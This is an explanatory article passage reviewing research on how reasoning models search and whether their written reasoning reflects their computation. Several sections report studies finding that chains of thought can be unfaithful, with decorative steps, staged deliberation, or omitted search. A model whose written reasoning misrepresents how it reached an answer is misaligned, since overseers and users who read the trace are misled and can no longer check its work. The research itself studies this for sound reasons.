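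Hou and Tang ran this kind of test on six models that have downloadable weights and wrote out their reasoning: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In the main task, called symbolic, five items named E1 to E5 each take a different value from V1 to V5. Facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leave exactly two, four or six solutions, and Hou and Tang told the models that any of them was acceptable. Each model answered each of 72 problems 32 times. For a second task, Hou and Tang took 48 logic puzzles about the residents of a row of houses and removed clues until each puzzle had two to four solutions.

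Every model strongly favoured one solution to each problem, its default. On symbolic problems with six solutions, the most frequent solution would make up about 26% of valid answers if the models chose at random, but its actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. Any two models had the same default on 63% to 91% of the symbolic problems, compared with about 30% by chance.

Hou and Tang had noticed that the defaults in the models' earlier answers often matched a search that first fills the item with the fewest permitted values. Programmers have long used this rule in solvers for such puzzles because it tends to expose dead ends early. To test whether the pattern held on new problems, the researchers generated 48 of them, prepared four versions of each, and fixed each search rule's predicted solution before the models answered. In the about 150 of 192 versions where the fewest-options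 rule and name order led to different solutions, all six models matched the fewest-options rule more often, by 26 to 45 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, at the lower end of that range, 42% of answers matched the fewest-options rule and 16% matched name order.

A model might start with the item that has the fewest options simply because the text names it most often. Each fact of the form "E1 is not in V2" removes one option and also mentions the item once. To separate the two effects, Hou and Tang repeated some facts in different words, which added mentions without removing options. The four models they tested still followed the number of options, by 33 to 56 points. They then replaced all the facts about one item with a single fact such as "E4 is V1 or V5", which gave it few options and few mentions. In this test, only the two gpt-oss models favoured the item with the fewest options. Olmo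 and Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear preference, so prominence in the text may partly explain their choices.

### Moving the default

The prediction about reversed lists also held. Hou and Tang replaced the labels V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, so that no familiar order remained, and listed the words in one order or its reverse. Reversing the order raised the share of the newly predicted solution by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three models they tested. Most of this effect came from the order of the list of values, while the order in which the facts excluded those values had an effect of only 4 to 7 points. A search would produce this pattern because it tries values in the order listed but has to check every constraint, wherever it appears.

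The researchers also told models which order to try the choices in and to keep the first one that led to a complete solution. On the symbolic task, the share of answers that matched the solution reached first in that order rose by 39 to 91 percentage points. Asking models to choose randomly among the valid solutions hardly changed how varied their answers were.

The models can find the solutions they neglect, so inability doesn't explain their preference for the default. On problems with six solutions, a name-order search reaches one solution last, and three of the models gave that solution in only 4% to 10% of attempts. When Hou and Tang added a clue that left just one solution, the same models gave it 95% to 100% of the time, whichever solution it was. But a clue makes a problem easier, and success with it doesn't show that the models considered that solution when they answered without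 the clue.

A result that fits the idea of a search less well came from asking four of the models for a different solution. They often found one. A program that had kept its place in the supposed search would have given the next solution in it, but the models did so more often than chance in only three of eight combinations of model and task.

### Where the ordered-search explanation falls short

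The fewest-options rule does not predict a model's default in every task. In finding a meeting time across several people's calendars, the earliest possible time predicted the default of five models, while Qwen3-1.7B tended to avoid it. In trip planning, the fewest-options rule failed to predict the default of any of the three models that did the task well enough to be included. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points need different colours, the rule predicted the default clearly better than the alternative rule only for the two gpt-oss models.

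Even on the symbolic puzzles, search procedures don't account for all of the answers. Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice to the answers of five models. The eight procedures accounted for 52% to 80% of the answers, depending on the model, and the rest looked like random choice.

The rule also describes only the models' outputs, and a fixed recipe like the one for the seating puzzle might produce the same defaults. The symbolic puzzles suit such recipes because every permitted pairing of an item and a value occurs in at least one solution. Any permitted first placement therefore leaves a solution possible, although later placements can lead to dead ends.

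The written reasoning adds some evidence of trial and error. In about 24 responses from each of three models, Hou and Tang marked the first value the model tried without deducing it, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". This guess matched the search rule's first guess in 18 of 23 responses from Olmo, but in only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B. The reasoning from Olmo and gpt-oss-20b was also about 2% longer for each dead end that the search would meet, while Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect.

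Retrieval doesn't explain these results well, because the favoured answer on new problems changes with the order of a list. An ordered search explains them well, but so would a fixed procedure that rarely fails on these puzzles. To tell the two apart, researchers need to give models problems hard enough that first attempts fail, and examine what the models write when that happens.

### Giving up good ideas

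Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, switch between approaches in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They split each chain of thought wherever the model moved to a new approach, often with a word such as "alternatively". On difficult problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, wrong answers contained an average of 418% more switches than correct ones across the models.

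This alone proves little, because a hard problem can cause both many switches and a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues asked whether the abandoned approaches could have worked. In one response, QwQ tried 25 approaches to a single problem. The first was sound and took 411 tokens, but the model abandoned it, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess. The researchers call this underthinking. They gave two other models the correct answers and had them judge every approach in the wrong responses. More than 70% of those responses were found to contain at least one promising approach.

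That figure is probably too high. In a check on 90 examples, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the bad approaches. If these errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of approving at least one approach in a response with ten approaches, all bad.

An intervention gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues cut the odds of words such as "alternatively" about twentyfold during the first 600 tokens of each new approach. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so at least some of its switches to a new approach had come too early. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and a prompt that told it not to give up halfway didn't help.

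Later work found the same pattern. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that underthinking is more frequent on harder mathematics problems and in wrong answers, including those of smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) reports that reasoning models often find early on an approach that can lead to the right answer, but keep switching anyway.

A search that abandons a branch too early is still a search, but it has a poor test for deciding which branches to drop. Yao and colleagues' crossword program is an example.

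### Wandering

A search can also lose track of what it has covered. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, gave six models tasks with known solution methods and had them write their steps in a format a program could check. The models were DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it (Llama-8B and Qwen-14B), QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3.

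In the Game of 24, the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8 make 24 as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Sonnet 3.7 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, as if it had not tried it before. QwQ-32B repeated the same two failed attempts 90 times and used up all its tokens. Other responses skipped parts of the search or returned to the wrong earlier choice when they backtracked.

To measure coverage, Lu and colleagues asked the models for every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. The list A, A, B, for example, has three. As the number of orderings grew, all six models found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner. The test is limited as evidence about search because a fixed procedure can generate all the orderings, and none of them is more promising than another. The missing orderings may therefore reflect mistakes in carrying out a long procedure more than poor judgement about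 alternatives.

A simple calculation shows why disorderly exploration can go unnoticed. Suppose that reaching a solution takes a series of two-way choices, and that at each one the solver has a 90% chance of not overlooking the branch it needs. Three such choices in a row leave a 73% chance of success, and thirty leave 4%. Several solutions help, because the solver needs only one of them. Lu and colleagues put this in a formula:

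chance of success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

Here q is the chance of not losing the branch at a choice, d is the depth of the tree and m is the number of solutions. The formula counts one choice fewer than the depth and treats the solutions as independent. With q = 0.9, it gives these results:

| Depth | One solution | Four solutions | Systematic search with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
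| 10 | 39% | 86% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 44% | 100% |
| 30 | 5% | 18% | 100% |

A wandering solver looks almost perfect on shallow problems with several solutions. By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement can look like a sudden leap. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of finding a single solution at depth 30 goes from 5% to 75%. The failures of early-2025 models on deep problems are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do.

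The last column overstates what systematic search can do, because a tree with 30 successive two-way choices has more than a billion endpoints, too many for any model to write out. On deep problems, a solver also has to choose which branches to skip, as AlphaZero does.

### Choosing where to look

Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, measured how well newer models direct their effort. They used life-and-death problems from Go, in which a player has to find the move that kills or saves a group of stones however the opponent replies. A program built around a language model turned each chain of thought into a tree, with a branch for every first move the tested model considered. In a check on 300 problems, the trees agreed with human experts' judgement 93% to 98% of the time.

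Accuracy fell when the models had to come up with candidate moves themselves. Kimi-K2.5 solved 52% of easy problems when given four moves to choose from. Without the list, it solved 27.8% of easy problems and 4.4% of hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of easy problems with a list and 19% of hard problems without one.

Bai and colleagues also scored each chain of thought for search efficiency. Half of the score depends on how little effort went into wrong moves, and the other half on how early the right move came up. Stronger models considered the right move sooner and spent more of their effort on it, but longer reasoning didn't reliably mean a better search. Most models still scored closer to a plain Monte Carlo tree search than to KataGo, a Go program that uses a trained network to guide its search.

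But the score mixes two abilities. A model can do badly because it organises its search poorly or because it knows too little Go to guess which move to try first. KataGo's network was trained on Go, so much of its lead may come from knowing the game better. For closed models such as Gemini, the researchers also had only summaries of the reasoning.

### A survey of reasoning traces

Puzzles and games are a small part of what reasoning models write about. In the current version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to look for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking a step and backtracking, in 192,212 reasoning traces from 18 models. The first version covered 171,485 traces from 17 models, according to The Decoder.

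Most of the traces, 169,552, come from 16 text models: DeepSeek-R1, six models distilled from it, three sizes of Qwen3, two of Olmo 3, DeepScaleR-1.5B, s1.1-32B, OpenThinker-32B and DeepHermes-3-Llama-3-8B. The rest are traces from Qwen3-Omni-30B analysing sound recordings and an existing set of curated traces about images. For comparison, people thought aloud while solving 30 problems, producing 1,346 traces. Fifteen of the text models solved the same problems.

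The models used nearly every element that people used, including backtracking, but they used them differently. They often began building a solution straight away. On problems with a standard method, 36% of traces started by reasoning forward from the given facts, and 45% did on diagnosis problems. Successful traces tended to start by picking out the relevant features of the problem. In an example described by The Decoder, a person solved a checkerboard puzzle with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates and going back and forth between hypotheses, before it reached a similar idea.

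On the 30 shared problems, models devoted a 71% smaller share of their reasoning to checking steps when they reached a wrong answer than when they reached a right one. They also checked their work much less on open-ended problems, where no calculation can confirm an answer, while people checked at similar rates on all types of problem. This is a serious gap, because a search depends on its test for keeping or dropping an option. Logical coherence was a much weaker sign of success in models than in people, because wrong model traces were usually coherent too.

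The relation between backtracking and success varies with the type of problem. Backtracking was more common in the models' correct traces than in their incorrect ones on the 30 shared problems, but it was associated with failure on problems with a standard method, perhaps because a model that has to backtrack on such a problem has already made a mistake.

Li and colleagues then turned the patterns of successful traces into instructions. For a moral dilemma, for example, the instructions told the model to identify the conflicting values, generate possible resolutions and trace where each one leads, which is close to a description of search. The five most accurate models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas and 9.7 on open-ended problems overall, whereas the five least accurate lost 3.6 points across all types of problem. So the stronger models may have abilities that they don't use unprompted. But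 the gain on dilemmas may partly come from the models' answers becoming more like Claude's, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution.

### When the words and the search come apart

Such surveys count passages that read like backtracking, but a passage can read that way without being a response to failure. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined distilled models trained on a mix of straightforward solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking ones by DeepSeek-R1. The models' style depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem. Starting the reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently triggered backtracking. Without intervention, the models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt performance, and did too little of it on arithmetic with altered rules,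 where it helped. In these models, exploring alternatives looks more like a learned habit of style than a judgement about the problem.

A model can also write about exploring without doing much of it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models that repeatedly chose what to test next in biochemical search tasks. The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces. But how strongly they expressed an intention to explore did not correlate with how rare their choices were or how much those choices differed from earlier ones, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered.

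## Does the written reasoning do the work?

If a model can write about exploring without exploring much, its written reasoning may also have less to do with its answer than it seems to. Three claims about that reasoning are easy to confuse:

- Writing more tokens before the answer makes the answer better.
- The benefit depends on what the tokens mean.
- The text describes how the model reached its answer.

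Few researchers dispute that writing out the reasoning helps. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that it improves results, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Every extra token gives the network more hidden states to compute with, whatever the token is. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tests whether this alone can help, using a small Llama model with 34 million weights and 4 layers trained on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

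On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model was right 100% of the time when a row of dots came before its answer. A model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, although it had trained for five times as many steps.

The dots mean nothing, but the hidden state at each one can store the sum of one pair of items, and the next layer can check all the pairs at once for a third item that completes them. If the model solves the puzzle this way, it searches the possible triples, and none of that search appears in the text.

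However, dots can't support every kind of search. A result the model writes down goes back into the first layer, where the network can build on it. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back. Dots only let a transformer check more options in parallel. Pfau and colleagues point out that it is still confined to TC0, as it would be if it answered immediately.

The model also needed special training to use the dots. Half of its examples had to spell out the sums of pairs, which a network can compute in parallel. When later steps in the written examples depended on earlier ones instead, as they do in ordinary reasoning, the dots didn't help in eight of nine training runs. Dots also didn't help Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time.

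Some larger models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) on small systems of equations. Adding meaningless filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. To check that the filler mattered, they took what the network had stored at the dots in one problem and copied it into another. This changed the second problem's answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% it produced the first problem's answer exactly.

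Brauer and colleagues also read the intermediate values from DeepSeek V3's hidden states. With dots, the values appeared at the same depths in the network as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So dots and written steps can both help, but the model computes differently with each. These problems allow only one way forward at each step, so the comparison doesn't cover choosing between alternatives.

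### Training on the wrong reasoning

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested text that, unlike dots, had detailed content, but about the wrong problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models of about 380 million weights from scratch to find routes through 30 × 30 mazes. As in the work of Lehnert and colleagues, the training text gave the maze, a record of an A∗ search and then the route. In a second version, they swapped the search records between mazes, so each maze kept its correct route but came with a record of searching a different maze.

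Models trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct search records and 83.3% for models trained on swapped records. On another type of maze, which can contain loops, models trained on swapped records solved 89.1%, while those trained on correct records solved 56.2%.

A swapped record contains no information about the maze being solved, so a model can't use it to keep track of its search and has to compute the route in its hidden states. This computation might resemble the method that Saparov and colleagues found in their small networks, which merged sets of reachable points, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not examine the hidden states. They found that accuracy dipped when only some of the records were swapped and recovered when all of them were. They concluded that consistency matters more than correctness in training text.

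Models trained on correct records also sometimes gave a valid route after an invalid record. This was rare on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of the valid routes followed a flawless record. But on mazes with loops, further training that rewarded valid routes raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid routes with a flawless record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The test is strict, since a single wrong operation makes a record thousands of tokens long invalid. A model may therefore have relied on most of a record that failed the test.

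The swapped records show that extra tokens can help a model even when they look like a search but are irrelevant to the problem. The experiment leaves open whether a model trained on relevant reasoning uses it, because these models were trained only on records that were useless as a guide to the maze. The records were swapped in the training data, although Quanta Magazine describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones. To find out what a reasoning model does with its own text, researchers have to change that text and see whether the answer changes.

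### Changing what the model wrote

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights, mostly on mathematics. They made small random changes to the numbers in one step of the reasoning, had the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average of the two changes, ignoring their signs:

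score = ½ · (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

For example, if changing a step lowers the probability from 90% to 80% in the first case and from 40% to 20% in the second, the score is 0.15.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lower-scoring half of its steps, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy, so some of the content matters.

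Some decorative steps were checks. In one type of test, the researchers introduced errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check after them, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Changing the hidden states at the check, in a direction typical of high-scoring steps, corrected up to about 51% of these answers, which suggests that the model could have used the check but did not do so by default.

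The share of decorative steps probably overstates how much of the text contributes nothing to the reasoning, especially if the model is searching. In the seating puzzle, trying A1 B2 leads to a dead end. Changing a detail of that attempt would usually still lead to a dead end and leave the final answer the same, even though ruling it out was part of the search. The test also demands an answer immediately after the step, so it misses any influence the step has on what the model would have written next. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with editing. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with alternatives the model wrote itself. A model may also rewrite a step that has been deleted.

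### A wrong answer that the model drops

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how each sentence of a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They used a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, the model wrote 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers, using only those continuations from the second set in which the model had replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning.

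Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, changed the final answers more than calculations did. When the model instead had to answer immediately, as in many earlier studies, calculations seemed to matter most. The two findings are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model will do without giving that calculation's result.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four for each of the five digits, for a total of 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a number's leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of a correct final answer rose sharply. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, checked both conversions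 and attributed the error to the leading zero.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences. Blocking the sentence in which it had decided to recheck the answer of 20 affected the later sentences that noted and explained the conflict. The model had two candidate answers, followed up both and dropped one because of what it found, which is how search in written text should look. But this is one example, and the study's main analysis covers only 20 pieces of reasoning from one model, on problems chosen to be at the edge of its ability.

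### Easy questions and hard ones

The role of the written reasoning seems to depend on whether the model needs it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' hidden states as they wrote. They compared the probes with another language model that read only the text and judged whether the text had settled on an answer.

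On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to the model's final answer throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and improved as the text progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, the text revealed the answer at almost the same rate as the hidden states, while the gap was larger for GPT-OSS.

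Backtracking also had some connection to what was happening inside the model. Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions. They found 2 per 100 steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5 in the others. Their summary describes such moments as occurring almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts, but a ratio of about two to one supports a much weaker claim. The shifts also did not reliably come just before or just after the words that seemed to express them.

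Training can also produce reasoning text that has little effect on the model's answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason by rewarding them only for correct answers. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 40 tasks such as geometry, sudoku and rearranging a matrix. To measure how much the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off after each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full text.

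During training, the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, these copies did about as well as the reasoning model or slightly better. On the remaining tasks, the reasoning model scored 18 points higher on average.

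Yu and colleagues found two ways to avoid this. For eight tasks with very low causal importance, they first trained the model on 64 pieces of reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini, and causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Adding a direct reward for causal importance also raised it, with about the same accuracy as before.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval is meant to explain why irrelevant text can work as well as valid reasoning. As he set it out for Quanta Magazine, and as Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, develop parts of it, the argument runs roughly like this:

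1. A reasoning model is a language model with further training, and the training adds no new mechanism.
2. That training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the text before it, so nothing ensures that the text contains valid steps.
3. For a language model, describing its reasoning step by step before giving a solution is harder than guessing the solution.
4. The training data contains a vast number of written solutions, and the network's internal numbers record how they resemble one another.
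5. The text before an answer makes useful parts of this material more likely to come up, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Related words may help, but they need not form an argument.
6. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks reward the combinations that turn out right. The model gets better at stitching answers together, mostly without learning a general method.

The point about rewards has good support from the maze experiments and from Yu and colleagues. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, also told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful reasoning. But the steps can still be valid even if training doesn't push the model towards valid ones.

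The third premise is the weakest, because reasoning can happen in the written text itself, and the premise treats the text only as a description of reasoning done elsewhere. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper does the calculation by writing out the steps. A problem with many dependent steps may be impossible to solve in one pass, even though each written step is easy.

Kambhampati and colleagues also express the idea about jogging the memory as an inequality, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

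P(correct solution | T and A) > P(correct solution | T)

The model would then learn to write a suitable A for each task. This is probably true, but a valid proof and a string of dots both satisfy the inequality, so satisfying it doesn't show whether the model is reasoning or retrieving.

The binary-digit problem shows why retrieval and reasoning are compatible. Both of the model's methods are standard, and it may well have retrieved them from its training. But that doesn't explain why it dropped 20 and kept 19, unless comparing two conflicting results also counts as retrieval.

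### Are the traces thoughts?

In a paper presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues mainly object to treating written reasoning as thoughts that a user can read to judge an answer. This is a narrower claim than the retrieval hypothesis. They accept that the reasoning improves answers and that parts of it may make sense to people, but argue that users can't rely on this. In an experiment they cite, showing people the reasoning or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend checking the solution itself.

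This is good advice whether or not models search. Their argument that the word "aha" can't mark a sudden change of mind is less convincing. They say that the model has no internal state that changes, and that the next pass differs only by one more token of context. But the network also has access to the hidden states of all the earlier tokens, and Boppana and colleagues found that the answer a probe reads from these states can change partway through. On one question about Python, the probe's confidence had risen to 90% for an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. The probe's answer then switched at about the point where the difference between versions came up in the text.

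Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and holds that the company's model reasons as a human would. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the proof about unit distances had relied on outside help such as Lean, he replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Because the model didn't use a proof checker, any search took place in the model and its text, but this doesn't show which parts of the text the model needed, or that those parts match what the network computed.

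Bubeck also dismisses much of the critical research as out of date. The 3SUM and maze experiments did use models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. But Zhao and colleagues found many decorative steps in a model with about a trillion weights, so size alone doesn't ensure that every step contributes to the answer.

### What an unfaithful trace leaves open

A trace can be unfaithful by describing a search the model didn't need. DeepSeek-R1's three rounds through the options for "New World Order" are probably an example, and counting such passages would exaggerate how much the model searches. But even in that case, the probe shows only that the answer was available early, and the network may have weighed the four options before it wrote the first word.

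A trace can also leave out a search the model carried out. The rows of dots in 3SUM are the extreme case, since the model may have checked every triple without writing any down. A solution with no false starts is therefore poor evidence that the model considered nothing else. And an invalid step or a false explanation in a trace doesn't mean that the rest had no effect. To find out whether the model compared alternatives, researchers have to disrupt one and see whether another takes its place.

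Outsiders can't run these tests on the best-known commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released what Quanta Magazine describes as a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. A summary may leave out failed attempts or make them look more orderly than they were. Researchers also can't use it to test how the model would have answered if its reasoning had been cut off halfway or one sentence had been replaced. The experiments on edited and resampled reasoning by Zhao and colleagues and Bogdan and colleagues used models with downloadable weights. For the commercial models, the companies would have to run such tests themselves or give outside researchers access.

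## Does reinforcement learning teach new strategies or select old ones?

When model weights are downloadable, researchers can also compare a reasoning model with the base model it started from. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may teach a model strategies that the base model lacked, or only make it use the better strategies it already had more often.

### One attempt or many

Researchers usually study this question using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. GPT-4's 49% in the Game of 24 was a pass@100 score, because a problem counted as solved if one of 100 chains of thought reached a correct answer.

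Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in 64 attempts, is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen to 50%. The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but the only problem it solves is one the base model could already solve with more tries.

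To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random set of k attempts would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models with up to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and measured its progress on those problems and on 821 new ones:

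| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Later training steps also helped far more on the training problems than on new ones.

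Yue and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared individual problems. With repeated attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Another trained model solved 20 of about 50 programming problems, and the model it started from solved 19 of those 20.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. Luck explains little of the result on easy problems, though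 the AIME check is very small. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs are hard to guess because they must pass a series of tests.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from rewards but had no such limit. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more options in generating text than in playing Go, so training relies on the base model to produce sensible attempts. Attempts that differ greatly from what the base model would write usually fail, and training then makes them less likely.

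There is also a simple arithmetical reason, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training shifts the model toward the success. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though problems it always fails are the most likely to need a new strategy.

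### Extending the range

Training can extend a network beyond its base model's range. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. The distilled model was trained on a stronger model's solutions, so it didn't have to discover them itself.

Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with training on a stronger model's solutions. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They then trained each model on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 on three sets of test problems rose by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

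Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the trained model solved the problem in 226 of them. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded. The result is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can do this, because the training also used the stronger model's solutions.

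One result in the same study comes closer to showing it. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-8B's pass@256 rose from 23.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. Each set has only 30 problems, so the first gain is four problems. But for a Llama model, the same method lowered pass@256 on MATH problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. So the decline that Yue and colleagues found is common but not universal.

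Longer training may also help. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, for the finding that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that sustained training improves reasoning modestly, but that a much larger gain comes from formatting answers correctly. Its most detailed results on individual problems suggest that training selects strategies the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed 29 GSM8K problems when it always picked the most likely token, and after training it solved them. When the researchers let the original model vary its choices, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

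### Habits that base models already have

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among strategies a model already has, its results should depend on which strategies the model starts with. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this by training two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

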